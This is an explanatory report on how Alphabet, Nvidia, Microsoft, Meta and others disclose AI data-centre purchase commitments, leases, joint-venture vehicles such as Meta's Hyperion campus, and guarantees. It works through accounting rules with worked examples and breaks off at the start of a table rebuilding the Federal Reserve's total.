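Suppose Firm B orders $3 billion of servers in July 2026 for delivery the following March. Until delivery, accountants call the order an executory contract, because both sides have only made promises: Firm B to pay and the manufacturer to deliver. Under US rules, Firm B normally records neither an asset for the servers it is due to receive nor a liability for their price. If it did record them, each would be $3 billion and the two would cancel out.

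The liability that Firm B records on delivery may be short-lived. If Firm B pays in May, the liability lasts two months, and if its financial year ends in December, the liability never appears in an annual balance sheet. Alphabet owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment, compared with $811.0 billion in purchase contracts and open orders, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for June.

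A deposit reduces the commitment. If Firm B paid $500 million when it ordered, it would record the deposit as an asset and have $2.5 billion left to pay. Microsoft reports that one category of its investment spending rose by $22.2 billion in the year to June, mainly "to facilitate the purchase of components". That spending probably includes deposits.

### When a loss comes before the delivery

US rules make an exception for companies that buy goods to resell. Suppose Firm C, a chip designer, has agreed to buy $10 billion of memory at a fixed price and cannot cancel. Demand then falls, and the products containing the memory will sell for $3 billion less than they cost. Firm C must immediately record a $3 billion loss and an equal liability, even though no memory has arrived. The other $7 billion stays in the notes. Firm C does not have to record the loss if its own customers have placed firm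 orders at prices that cover the cost.

Nvidia recorded a loss of this kind in the quarter to April 2025. After the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it held and related purchases it had committed to make.

The rule does not cover Firm B's servers, because Firm B will use them rather than sell them. If demand for AI computing collapsed before March, Firm B would generally record no loss on the order until the servers arrived. It would then have to write down their value if it no longer expected to earn back their cost. International rules are stricter on such orders, as they are on leases that become loss-making before they start.

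Alphabet's supply contracts cover both equipment for its data centres and components for products it will sell. It sells some of its own AI chips, called TPUs, to customers, and its stock of goods for sale grew from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of 2026. Alphabet does not split the contract amount between equipment and components in its note on these contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the early-loss rule would apply to.

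### What companies have to disclose

The US standard on commitments, ASC 440, requires a company to disclose details of an unconditional purchase obligation, a promise to pay fixed or minimum amounts for future goods or services, if the contract meets three conditions. It must have more than a year left to run. The buyer must be unable to cancel except in unlikely circumstances, with the supplier's consent, or by paying a penalty so large that the buyer will almost certainly continue with the contract. The contract must also have helped to finance the plant or equipment that will provide the goods or services. The company must disclose the fixed amount in total and, where it can, for each of the next five years. Disclosing the present value is optional.

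The financing condition closely fits the ECB's argument. It dates from 1981, when a typical case was a pipeline or processing plant whose owner had borrowed against its customers' promises to pay. A memory factory that expands relying on a contract with Nvidia is in much the same position.

Many ordinary chip orders would not meet the financing condition. Companies disclose them partly because a separate SEC rule requires the management discussion to cover material cash payments due under known contracts. Until 2020 the SEC required a table of these payments, with a line for purchase obligations. Companies now choose their own layout.

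As a result, the companies' totals cover slightly different commitments. Microsoft includes open purchase orders, which are orders it has placed but not yet received. Amazon excludes open orders that support its normal operations, on the grounds that it can generally cancel them. Alphabet reports $707.0 billion in its notes, for contracts with more than a year left, and $811.0 billion in its management discussion, which also covers open orders. Switching from one Alphabet figure to the other would change the group's total by $104 billion.

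### Firm orders, take-or-pay contracts and announcements

A firm purchase order specifies what the buyer will receive, when and at what price. If the buyer refuses delivery, the supplier can claim damages, but US law normally subtracts what the supplier can get by reselling the goods. Refusing delivery might therefore cost the buyer little during a chip shortage, but it could cost most of the purchase price in a glut, when the buyer is most likely to want to cancel.

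Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer generally cannot reduce the minimum payment, even if the supplier finds another customer. This makes the contract more useful to a lender, who can count on the supplier receiving a known amount of income.

Announced deals may commit the buyer to much less than the headline amount. Suppose Firm B announces an agreement to rent computing capacity from a cloud company "worth up to $40 billion over eight years". Firm B must pay at least $2 billion a year for four years, and can extend the contract for another four years at the same price. The remaining $24 billion depends on a second site that the cloud company has not yet found, and the two sides have signed only a letter of intent for it.

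| Part of the announcement | Amount | Binding on Firm B? |
|---|---|---|
| First four years | $8 billion | Yes |
| Option for four more years | $8 billion | Only if Firm B takes it up |
| Second site | $24 billion | No, unless the two sides sign a contract |
| Announced total | $40 billion | $8 billion |

Firm B would report $8 billion of commitments. A list of AI deals compiled from press releases would show five times as much.

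In its August results announcement, Nvidia described partnerships with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. This figure concerns finance, not purchases, and little of it is binding because the partnerships are "subject to definitive agreements". The money would come from other investors. Nvidia's own commitments to invest in other companies stood at $25 billion in late July, and some of those depended on conditions.

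Because the ECB and the Federal Reserve used amounts from company accounts, their totals should largely exclude announcements that have not become contracts.

### Amounts by company

| Company | Purchase commitments | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $707.0 billion | 30 June 2026 | Supply, energy and content contracts with more than a year left |
| Nvidia | $279 billion | 26 July 2026 | Supplies and manufacturing capacity |
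| Microsoft | $194.1 billion | 30 June 2026 | Open orders and take-or-pay contracts, mainly for data centres |
| Amazon | $84.8 billion | 31 December 2025 | Unconditional purchase obligations, without generally cancellable orders |

Alphabet, Nvidia and Microsoft make up about $1.18 trillion of the $1.93 trillion that Cape Fear Advisors found, if the newsletter used the same lines of the accounts. Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Broadcom would then make up the other roughly $750 billion. These four companies' share would be smaller if the $1.93 trillion also includes Microsoft's $34.6 billion of construction contracts or Nvidia's contracts for cloud services.

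Some of these amounts have grown very quickly. Alphabet's wider total rose by nearly $500 billion in three months to $811.0 billion, according to Shopifreaks' *Alphabet's contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Nvidia's supply commitments had risen from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January. They reached $119 billion in April and more than doubled in the next quarter, according to the July accounts of Nvidia (2026).

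Alphabet and Nvidia together added around $650 billion in about one quarter, equal to a third of all the purchase contracts Cape Fear Advisors found at the seven companies, so the same count three months earlier would have been far smaller. A later count would be larger, at least for Nvidia. In November, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's commitments at $390 billion, or $540 billion including commitments to customers. Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, identifies the $390 billion as supply commitments, which means they grew nearly eightfold in a year.

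### Chips and servers

A hyperscaler may buy AI chips directly from the designer, but it often buys complete servers containing the chips from a manufacturer. Nvidia counts these manufacturers among its direct customers, and cloud companies among both its direct and indirect customers.

Microsoft expects to pay $169.0 billion of its $194.1 billion in purchase commitments, or 87 per cent, by June 2027. Alphabet's commitments run longer. It expects to complete most of its supply contracts by 2030, and these contracts make up what it calls the "significant majority" of the $707.0 billion.

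The payments overlap heavily with the companies' published investment plans. Alphabet classes $200.7 billion of its wider total as short-term, which normally means due within a year. It plans capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, about 60 per cent of it on servers, according to S&P Global (2026). Adding Alphabet's investment plan to its commitments would count much of the same equipment twice, although the periods differ and the commitments also include content and electricity.

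Cancellation terms are harder to find than amounts. Amazon describes its routine orders as generally cancellable, which suggests that it could drop some of them at little cost. Alphabet says only that its $707.0 billion consists of "fixed or guaranteed" commitments. For the largest orders, the public may learn the number of chips but not the terms. In its August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million Nvidia processors by mid-2028. That figure does not show how many Amazon had already ordered, or what it would owe if it cancelled.

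### Chip makers' orders for memory and factory capacity

Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to make them, and it also buys the memory that goes beside each chip. Of its $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments, $92 billion falls due by January 2027, $87 billion in the following financial year and $88 billion in the year to January 2029. The remaining $12 billion is due later.

Suppliers want these promises because new factories are expensive and the demand might not last. Nvidia makes them because it fears running short of parts. It has three major memory suppliers and expects memory to remain scarce until about January 2028, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. In November, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of the system.

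The $279 billion is less firm than a total of signed orders. Nvidia lets suppliers buy materials according to criteria it sets, and in some cases it can cancel, postpone or adjust an agreement before placing a firm order. Nvidia warns that changes may bring extra costs but gives no figure. A supplier that has already bought materials or installed machinery will presumably want compensation.

Nvidia has also committed itself further ahead than Microsoft, a big buyer of AI hardware. Most of Microsoft's purchase commitments fall due by June 2027, while Nvidia has promised its suppliers $175 billion for the two years after January 2027. Nvidia acknowledges that customers may delay purchases because they lack finished data centres or money. If they do, Nvidia could have to take components before it has buyers for the finished systems.

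### Power

In long-term power contracts, data centre companies pay utilities or the owners of power plants. These are the longest purchase contracts in Alphabet's accounts, with terms of two to 26 years and payments until 2054. They generally have take-or-pay minimums and what Alphabet calls "substantive termination fees".

Suppose Firm B agrees to buy electricity for fifteen years at $60 per megawatt-hour. It expects to use 8 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly what a one-gigawatt campus uses when running most of the time, but the contract sets a minimum of 6 million a year. Firm B must therefore pay at least $360 million a year, and it discloses the fifteen-year total of $5.4 billion. If it uses as much as it expects, it will pay $7.2 billion.

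If the data centre is half empty one year and uses only 4 million megawatt-hours, Firm B pays $240 million for that electricity and another $120 million for electricity it did not use. If Firm B left the contract early, it would have to pay the termination fee, which suppliers often set high enough to recover what they spent on the plant or the grid connection.

The disclosed amount can also be zero for a contract that will cost a great deal. A company may agree to buy whatever a wind farm produces, at a fixed price, with no minimum quantity. Alphabet's total, for example, excludes power contracts that have no fixed or minimum commitment. So any count based on these disclosures will understate future spending on power.

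### Computing capacity from other cloud companies

Even companies that sell cloud computing sometimes rent it from others. S&P Global reports that Alphabet is adding cloud capacity from other providers, which costs more than its own, because it cannot build fast enough. Anthropic rents much more relative to its size, and has committed to buy at least five gigawatts of capacity from Google, according to Fortune (2026).

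Nvidia gives unusual detail about two kinds of computing contract in its accounts. In the first, it is an ordinary customer and has promised to pay cloud companies $29 billion for capacity it intends to use to develop its own AI models and self-driving software. Most of the payments are due by January 2031.

The other $36 billion is closer to a guarantee. Nvidia introduced these contracts in the quarter to July for selected AI cloud companies that buy its hardware. It agrees to rent capacity from them, typically for six years, but the cloud company can stop supplying Nvidia at will and sell the capacity to anyone who will pay more. Nvidia describes no such right for itself. Its commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, so it may pay very little if demand is strong, and even receive a share of the revenue, but it has to pay for computing power that nobody else wants if demand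 is weak. The contracts are also a form of circular financing, because Nvidia is supporting customers that buy its own products.

### When a computing contract is a lease

A contract to use someone else's servers can be either a lease or a service. Under the US lease standard, ASC 842, the contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset. Control means that the customer gets almost all of the benefit from the asset and decides how to use it.

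If Firm B pays for exclusive use of a particular hall of servers and decides which programs run on them and when, the contract is probably a lease, even if it is called a cloud service. If Firm B instead buys a certain number of processor-hours, and the cloud company can run the work on any suitable machine in several data centres, the contract is for a service.

In cases between these two, the answer often depends on whether the supplier can swap the equipment. A contractual right to do so counts only if the supplier can use it in practice and would gain from using it. A cloud company that has wired together 50,000 processors for one customer might have the legal right to move that customer to other equipment but no realistic way of doing so.

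The distinction has little effect on the amount disclosed before a contract starts, because companies generally report both kinds at face value. It matters a great deal once the contract starts. Suppose Firm B rents capacity for six years at $1 billion a year, paid at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 5.5 per cent.

| Date | If the contract is a service | If the contract is a lease |
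|---|---|---|
| Before the start | $6 billion commitment in the notes | $6 billion commitment in the notes, as a lease not yet commenced |
| At the start | $6 billion commitment in the notes | $5.0 billion recorded liability |
| After two years | $4 billion commitment in the notes | $3.5 billion recorded liability |

If a contract is classed as a service, the unused part stays off the balance sheet until the contract ends. Growth in commitments may therefore reflect a shift from leases to services as well as more spending. The Federal Reserve's split between leases and other contracts also depends partly on judgements about which contracts count as leases.

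Some contracts combine a lease with a commitment to buy services. The rent for a data centre, for example, may include security, cooling and maintenance. US rules allow a tenant to separate the payments for these services from the rent or to treat the whole amount as a lease, so two companies with identical contracts can report different amounts of leases and purchase commitments.

The same test applies to power contracts. If Firm B buys all the electricity from a particular gas plant and decides when it runs, the contract is probably a lease of the plant. If the owner decides that, Firm B is usually just buying electricity.

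A tenant can also keep a lease of twelve months or less off its balance sheet, even after the lease starts. In June Alphabet signed a short-term lease worth about $5.8 billion, which it reports separately. The $85.2 billion it reports for longer leases that have not started does not include this amount.

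## Joint ventures, special-purpose vehicles and guarantees

In the leases described so far, the tenant usually has no connection to the developer beyond paying rent. In some of the largest recent deals, the tenant also owns part of its landlord and has promised to cover some of the landlord's losses. The landlord in these deals is usually a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity set up to own one project and borrow against its income. If several investors own it, it is also a joint venture.

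### How a vehicle pays for a data centre

Firm B could use a vehicle for its $10 billion data centre as follows.

1. An investment fund puts in $1.6 billion and Firm B puts in $0.4 billion, so the fund owns 80 per cent of the vehicle and Firm B owns 20 per cent. Firm B may contribute land or a half-finished building instead of cash.
2. The vehicle borrows the other $8 billion from bond investors or private credit funds.
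3. The vehicle builds the data centre and owns it. Firm B may manage the construction.
4. Firm B rents the building for $1 billion a year and installs its own servers.
5. The vehicle pays its lenders out of the rent and divides what is left between its owners.

If the vehicle repays the loan over fifteen years at 5.5 per cent, it pays its lenders about $800 million a year. The other $200 million of the annual rent, less running costs and tax, goes to the owners. Firm B receives a fifth of that, so it gets back up to $40 million of its rent each year.

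According to the BIS, the hyperscaler typically holds a minority stake and signs either a long lease or an agreement to buy the data centre's capacity. This replaces a large outlay on construction with operating costs spread over many years. The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing", and the ECB similarly calls such commitments "debt-like".

### Who has to consolidate the vehicle

Whether the $8 billion loan appears in Firm B's accounts depends on consolidation, which means including another entity's assets and debts in a company's own accounts. The table shows Firm B's balance sheet after the building is finished but before the lease starts.

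| | Firm B leaves the vehicle out | Firm B consolidates the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Assets from the deal | Its stake, $0.4 billion | The building, $10 billion |
| Debt from the deal | None | $8 billion |
| The fund's share of the vehicle | None | $1.6 billion |

A company normally consolidates another if it holds more than half of the voting shares. Firm B, with 20 per cent, would not consolidate the vehicle.

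However, shareholdings are a poor guide to who controls an entity that exists only to own one building, because a tenant with no shares might still run the project through its contracts. US rules therefore have a different test for "variable interest entities". According to the accounting firm PwC, an entity can qualify if its shareholders, taken together, lack the power to direct its most important activities, do not have to absorb its expected losses, or have no right to its remaining profits. A guarantee from the tenant can be enough, because it shifts some of the losses away from the shareholders.

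The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US standards, sets two conditions for consolidating such an entity. According to FASB (2015), a company must consolidate if it has both:

- the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance; and
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

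Suppose Firm B has guaranteed much of the building's value. It meets the second condition, because it could lose a lot of money if the value fell. Whether it meets the first depends on who makes the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results. Suppose those decisions are who the next tenant will be and when to sell. If the fund makes them, Firm B leaves the vehicle off its balance sheet. If Firm B makes them, it has to put the whole $8 billion loan on its balance sheet, even though it owns only a fifth of the vehicle.

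Sometimes no party meets both conditions. *Control and Consolidation*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, allows for this, for example when no single party makes the important decisions. The debt then appears only in the vehicle's own accounts, which a private vehicle generally does not have to publish.

The test grew out of the collapse of Enron, a US energy company, in 2001. In Weaver's *Complex VIE Guidance Offers an Escape Clause for Private Companies*, Billy Atkinson, a former chair of a FASB council, recalls that Enron had left financing off its balance sheet even though it guaranteed all of it. Under the rule that followed, a company had to consolidate a vehicle if it was exposed to most of the expected losses or gains, according to PwC (2014). In 2009, FASB replaced that rule with the present test, which requires both power and exposure. A company can now bear most of a vehicle's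 likely losses and still leave the debt out of its accounts if someone else makes the decisions that matter most.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta used this structure for Hyperion, its data centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 per cent of the joint venture and Meta owns 20 per cent (Bloomberg, *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center*, October 2025). They agreed to pay their shares of about $27 billion in development costs. That sum covers the buildings and their long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment, so it appears to exclude the servers.

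In its quarterly report for March 2026, Meta (2026) confirms the 20 per cent stake and the $27 billion, and gives the main terms of the leases and the guarantee.

| Term | Hyperion |
|---|---|
| Start of the leases | 2029 |
| First lease term | Four years for each property |
| Renewal | Meta's option, up to 20 years in total |
| Rent for the first term | About $12.31 billion |
| Residual value guarantee | About $28 billion at first, decreasing over time |

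The bonds are missing from Meta's note because Meta did not issue them. Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity for the project. The debt is rated A+, one step below Meta's AA-, and yields 6.58 per cent, about 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds. In its October 2025 announcement, Meta describes debt sold to the bond manager PIMCO and others as part of the capital Blue Owl raised. That suggests the borrower is an entity on Blue Owl's side, one level above the joint venture that owns the campus.

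The project's debt and its development costs are separate figures, though both are $27 billion. Blue Owl's 80 per cent share of the costs is $21.6 billion, so the project raised $5.4 billion more than Blue Owl needs for construction. Much of the difference probably pays interest until the rent begins. At 6.58 per cent, interest on $27 billion is almost $1.8 billion a year.

Meta's rent averages about $3.1 billion a year over the first term. If the borrower repaid $27 billion in twenty equal annual payments from the start of the leases, each payment would be about $2.5 billion, including interest. The rent would cover this, but Meta could leave after the fourth payment, when the borrower would still owe about $24 billion.

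The residual value guarantee covers that risk, and Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

Meta has used the same structure again. In July, Meta (2026) and the investment firm BlackRock announced a venture for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with development costs of about $14 billion. BlackRock's funds own 80 per cent and are raising $12.5 billion of debt. Meta again has four-year leases that it can extend to 20 years, and has guaranteed the campus's value up to about $13 billion.

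Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion to the El Paso venture, and BlackRock contributed about $4.9 billion in cash. Meta then received about $1 billion back to bring its stake to 20 per cent and BlackRock's to 80 per cent. A hyperscaler can therefore use a vehicle to recover money it has already spent on a site, as well as to avoid spending more. The companies announced the deal on 28 July, so a count of commitments for the second quarter should not include its leases or guarantee.

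### Why Meta leaves the venture out

Meta could clearly lose a significant amount on Hyperion through its 20 per cent stake and $28 billion guarantee. It does not consolidate the venture because, according to its March report, it lacks the power to direct the activity that matters most. Meta identifies that activity as remarketing the campus, which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties.

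The leases' first term of four years supports this argument. If Meta had promised to stay for twenty years, nobody would need to look for another tenant until the late 2040s. It would then be easier to argue that the most important activities were construction and day-to-day management, which Meta handles for the venture. The short first term therefore helps Meta both by limiting the rent it has to disclose and by making the decisions it does not control more important.

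One weakness in Meta's position is that Meta itself decides whether the campus needs a new tenant, because it can keep the whole campus for up to twenty years by renewing its lease. Meta can reply that the venture's owners must still plan for it to leave, and that most of the value of a long-lived building depends on what happens after a four-year lease.

Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, highlighted the decision in its report on the 2025 accounts as one that required especially difficult judgement, which confirms that the treatment was open to argument. US auditors have to identify such matters, and they often identify at least one at a large company, so Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) goes too far in calling the comment a rare warning. If Ernst & Young had thought the treatment materially wrong, it would have had to qualify its opinion or reject the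 accounts.

US rules require a company to keep reviewing whether it controls a variable interest entity, so the answer could also change. If Meta gained control over the choice of future tenants, for example, it might have to bring the campus into its accounts. Whether it also had to include the bonds would depend partly on who controlled the entity that issued them.

### What Meta might have to pay

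In a 2011 paper, staff at the IASB and FASB, the international and US accounting standard-setters, found that most residual value guarantees came from third parties, typically the manufacturers of the leased asset. At Hyperion, the tenant itself gives the guarantee.

Meta may have to pay if it ends a lease or decides not to renew it and certain other conditions hold. It would pay at most the difference between the property's fair value at that time and the agreed threshold for that property. The thresholds initially total about $28 billion and decrease over time. Meta says in the October announcement that the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations.

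Suppose that Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033 and that the threshold has fallen to $24 billion by then. The $24 billion figure is an assumption, because Meta does not publish the yearly thresholds.

| Value of the campus in 2033 | Payment under the guarantee | First-term rent plus payment |
|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | None | $12.3 billion |
| $18 billion | $6 billion | $18.3 billion |
| $8 billion | $16 billion | $28.3 billion |

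The table treats the campus as one property, but the guarantee applies to each property separately. If Meta left two buildings, one worth $0.5 billion more than its threshold and the other worth $0.8 billion less, it would owe $0.8 billion, unless another term of the contract let it subtract the $0.5 billion gain.

Meta can avoid or postpone a payment by renewing. In the worst case in the table, leaving would cost $16 billion at once. Staying for another four years at the same rent would cost $12.3 billion, and Meta could keep using the buildings. The threshold would also be lower by the end of that period. Meta might therefore keep space it has little need for, especially if a glut of data centres had pushed down the campus's value.

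Either choice brings in money for the bondholders. If Meta stays, it keeps paying rent. If it leaves, it makes up any shortfall below the threshold, and the owners can sell the campus or find another tenant. As long as the threshold is at least as high as the remaining debt, the bondholders depend much more on Meta's ability to pay than on the future price of data centres. They still face other risks, including a failure to meet the conditions of the guarantee, but the arrangement helps explain why the bonds are rated so close to Meta itself.

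Blue Owl's investors get the larger share of any gain if the campus is worth more than the threshold, while Meta covers much of the loss if it is worth less. In return, Meta can leave after four years, and it pays nothing under the guarantee if the campus has held its value.

### When a company has to record a guarantee

US accountants treat Meta's promise differently from a guarantee of another company's debt or rent. Under ASC 460, the US standard on guarantees, a company that issues such a guarantee generally records its fair value as a liability at the time, as PwC explains. Fair value is roughly what an independent company would charge to take on the risk, and it is usually far below the maximum payment.

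Suppose Firm C guarantees $2 billion of a cloud company's rent, and an independent guarantor would charge $40 million for the same guarantee. Firm C records a $40 million liability and discloses the $2 billion maximum in its notes, even if it thinks it will almost certainly never have to pay.

Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* distinguishes between the initial liability for standing ready to pay and any later loss if the guarantor has to pay. If the cloud company gets into difficulty, Firm C has to consider recording a further amount. Depending on the type of guarantee, it records that amount when the loss becomes probable or earlier, as soon as it expects some loss over the life of the contract.

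A tenant's guarantee of the value of the asset it rents is exempt from this standard and comes under the lease rules. The accounting firm Grant Thornton explains that the tenant includes in its lease payments only the amount it will probably owe under the guarantee. Under the previous US lease rules, the tenant counted the full guaranteed amount in a measure called minimum lease payments.

This is why Meta's judgement that payments at Hyperion are "not probable" keeps the guarantee off its balance sheet. The leases also have not started, so Meta has no lease liability to add a payment to. Meta will have to reassess the guarantee when they start in 2029.

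In US accounting, "probable" means that an event is likely to occur, and accountants usually look for a chance well above 50 per cent. If Meta thought there was a 30 per cent chance of paying $10 billion, the expected cost would be $3 billion, but under the lease rules it would generally record nothing. The absence of a liability therefore means only that Meta does not consider a payment probable, and it may still expect the guarantee to cost it something on average.

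Small differences in a contract can change how a company must account for it. If Meta had guaranteed the bonds themselves, it would probably have had to record the guarantee's fair value from the start under ASC 460. Meta instead guaranteed the value of the campus, which gives bondholders similar protection but falls under the more lenient lease rule.

The difference is even larger if the landlord can force the tenant to buy the building. Grant Thornton calls this right similar to a residual value guarantee, but the tenant must include the full purchase price in its lease payments. Suppose the agreed price is $9 billion and the building turns out to be worth $6 billion. A tenant that has to buy it loses $3 billion, as does a tenant that gave a $9 billion residual value guarantee. But at the start of the lease, the tenant that can be forced to buy includes $9 billion in its lease payments,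 before discounting, while the tenant that gave the guarantee includes nothing if it thinks a payment is unlikely.

### What a count of commitments picks up from Hyperion

The ECB and the Federal Reserve counted the technology companies' commitments, so an analyst following their approach would find only part of Hyperion's financing.

| Item | Amount | Would a count include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | Yes, with leases not yet commenced |
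| Residual value guarantee | About $28 billion | Yes, if the count includes guarantees at their maximum |
| Meta's remaining contributions to the venture | About $3.3 billion (inferred) | Possibly |
| Meta's investment in the venture at the end of March | $2.37 billion | No, it is an asset on Meta's balance sheet |
| Rent for the next 16 years, if Meta renews at the same rate | About $49 billion | No, Meta has not promised to renew |
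| Bonds | More than $27 billion | No, another entity owes the money |

Hyperion's rent should be part of Meta's $279 billion of leases not yet commenced. It would make up only 4 or 5 per cent of that total, even though the campus is among the best-known projects of its kind.

Meta reports a maximum exposure to loss of $45.99 billion on the venture, which is the sum of its investment so far, its future contributions, the first-term rent and the full guarantee. The table's $3.3 billion for future contributions is that total minus the other three amounts, so it is approximate.

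The rent and the guarantee alone come to about $40.3 billion, for a campus that costs $27 billion to develop. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Meta could owe both, because it might pay four years of rent, leave, and then have to cover a fall in the campus's value. But $40.3 billion is an upper limit, which Meta would pay only if the campus were worthless and the threshold were still at its starting level.

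Adding the bonds would bring the total to more than $67 billion, about two and a half times the development costs, but would count many of the same dollars twice. Meta pays rent to the venture, which passes much of it to its owners, and Blue Owl's side uses its share to pay the bondholders. If Meta leaves and pays under the guarantee, that money can also help repay the bonds. Lenders advanced the bond money against Meta's promises of rent and a guarantee, which are what Meta might have to pay.

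It is therefore correct to leave the bonds out of a count of Meta's commitments. A count of how much investors had lent to AI projects would include the bonds but not the rent. Adding all three amounts would give neither total.

### Alphabet's backstops

A credit backstop is a promise to pay a lender or landlord if another company fails to pay. Meta's guarantee at Hyperion differs because it does not depend on another company's default. Companies use backstops when a data centre operator or its tenant is too small, new or heavily indebted to borrow cheaply on its own.

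Suppose an operator wants to borrow $3 billion for a data centre whose only tenant is a young cloud company. Lenders might refuse or charge a high rate because the tenant could fail within a few years. If Alphabet promises to cover the rent if the tenant defaults, the lenders can rely on Alphabet's much stronger credit. Alphabet pays nothing unless that happens, and it could benefit if the deal secures computing capacity it needs or sells more of its chips.

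Alphabet had the largest guarantees among the Federal Reserve's seven companies in mid-2026. Cape Fear Advisors found $51.4 billion in its accounts, compared with $29 billion at Broadcom, $28 billion at Meta, $3.5 billion at Nvidia and $3.3 billion at Oracle. Alphabet describes $43.8 billion of its total as "credit backstops we have provided to data center VIEs". VIEs are variable interest entities, which include the Hyperion venture.

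The newsletter counts this $43.8 billion as guarantees, which it describes as the conservative choice. Without that amount, the guarantees at the seven companies would fall from $115 billion to about $71 billion.

At the end of 2025, Alphabet's backstops included guarantees of up to $5.7 billion for companies buying equipment with long delivery times to supply it with electricity under future contracts. If Alphabet had to pay, it might receive some of the equipment. It judged the fair value of these obligations to be immaterial. The guarantees ran until August 2026 at the latest, much shorter than a typical data centre lease.

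A total that includes both leases and guarantees can count the same rent twice. If Alphabet guaranteed a data centre lease for Anthropic, the ECB could find the rent in Anthropic's accounts and the guarantee in Alphabet's, though the landlord would collect the rent only once. If the tenant were outside the ECB's eight companies, the total would include the guarantee but not the rent.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

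Nvidia's guarantees were small until August 2026. At the end of July, it had guaranteed about $3.5 billion of data centre rent for cloud companies that use its chips. Nvidia accounts for these guarantees as credit derivatives, which companies record at fair value and revalue regularly. The fair value of Nvidia's guarantees was not significant. The cloud companies had put $712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party, which could cover part of any loss.

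On 17 August, Nvidia agreed to a far larger guarantee, of up to $105 billion, for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, an energy developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is developing the site, and OpenAI will rent it. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) report in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that the guarantee is meant to help OpenAI lease the campus. It covers "land, power and shell", meaning the site, its electricity and the buildings without the computing equipment.

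The $105 billion is a cap, and Nvidia's exposure will build up gradually. The first part of the campus has nine phases, which total about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. Each phase's guarantee generally takes effect when its lease starts, and the guaranteed amount should then shrink over the 20-year lease. Nvidia expects the first phase to be complete in its 2029 financial year, which runs from early 2028 to January 2029.

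The amount at risk may never reach the cap, because earlier guarantees shrink before later ones begin. Suppose, for simplicity, that each phase starts with a guarantee of $11.7 billion, one phase opens each year, and each guarantee falls by a twentieth of its original amount every year. When the ninth phase opens, the first guarantee will have fallen by 40 per cent. The nine together will then total about $84 billion, and the total will decline from there. Faster construction would bring the peak closer to $105 billion.

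Nvidia has to pay only if the tenant, an OpenAI affiliate, becomes insolvent or misses payments and fails to make them up. Cape Fear Advisors quote the triggers as "specified tenant insolvency or uncured monetary default events". Even then, the guarantee covers only defined parts of the rent and power bills. It can end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, which suggests that it is meant to make up for the tenant's weaker credit.

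In return, the campus will use Nvidia's AI systems almost exclusively. Nvidia (2026) also says it will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and has an option to support the rest of the campus, which is planned for eight gigawatts. This is a clear example of circular financing, because Nvidia is investing in the landlord, guaranteeing the tenant's payments, and expects to supply the chips for the buildings.

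*OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia had discussed an even larger guarantee, of roughly $250 billion, and that the final deal raised concerns about artificial demand for chips. The guarantee alone does not show that the demand is artificial, since OpenAI may have plenty of uses for the computing power and still lack the credit rating that lenders want for a 20-year lease. But Nvidia's future sales at the site will be a less reliable sign of independent demand, because Nvidia is taking on part of the risk that the customer cannot pay.

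If a count taken after the second quarter included this guarantee at its maximum amount, it would nearly double the $115 billion of guarantees at the seven companies the Fed covered. It would still leave out OpenAI's rent, because neither central bank included OpenAI.

Companies can also provide similar support without a formal guarantee. Nvidia has signed about $20 billion of data centre leases that it expects to transfer to other companies. The leases run for about fifteen years and should start in its 2028 or 2029 financial year. Nvidia is the tenant until the transfer. Afterwards, it would normally remain liable if the new tenant failed to pay, unless the landlord released it. A count of commitments would classify these contracts as leases, even though Nvidia does not plan to use the buildings.

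At the end of March, Meta had agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of computing capacity from a cloud company over five years. The amount falls if the supplier sells the capacity to others. Like Nvidia's $36 billion of contracts with AI cloud companies, the agreement protects the supplier against weak demand. Meta reports it separately from its ordinary purchase commitments, so an analyst has to decide whether to count it as a purchase, treat it as a guarantee or leave it out.

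## Rebuilding the total from company filings

At mid-2026, the leases, purchase contracts and guarantees in the eight companies' filings total about $3.77 trillion, close to but below the ECB's figure of more than $4 trillion. Adding contracts that Anthropic signed after June, or using wider definitions for some of the other companies, brings the total above $4 trillion. Most of the $3.77 trillion comes from a published reconstruction of the Federal Reserve's seven-company count, and the rest from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

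### The seven companies in the Federal Reserve's count

Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' accounts nearest to 30 June, adding the amounts at face value and counting each guarantee at its cap.

| Category | Rebuilt amount | Share of rebuilt total | Fed's chart (approximate reading) |
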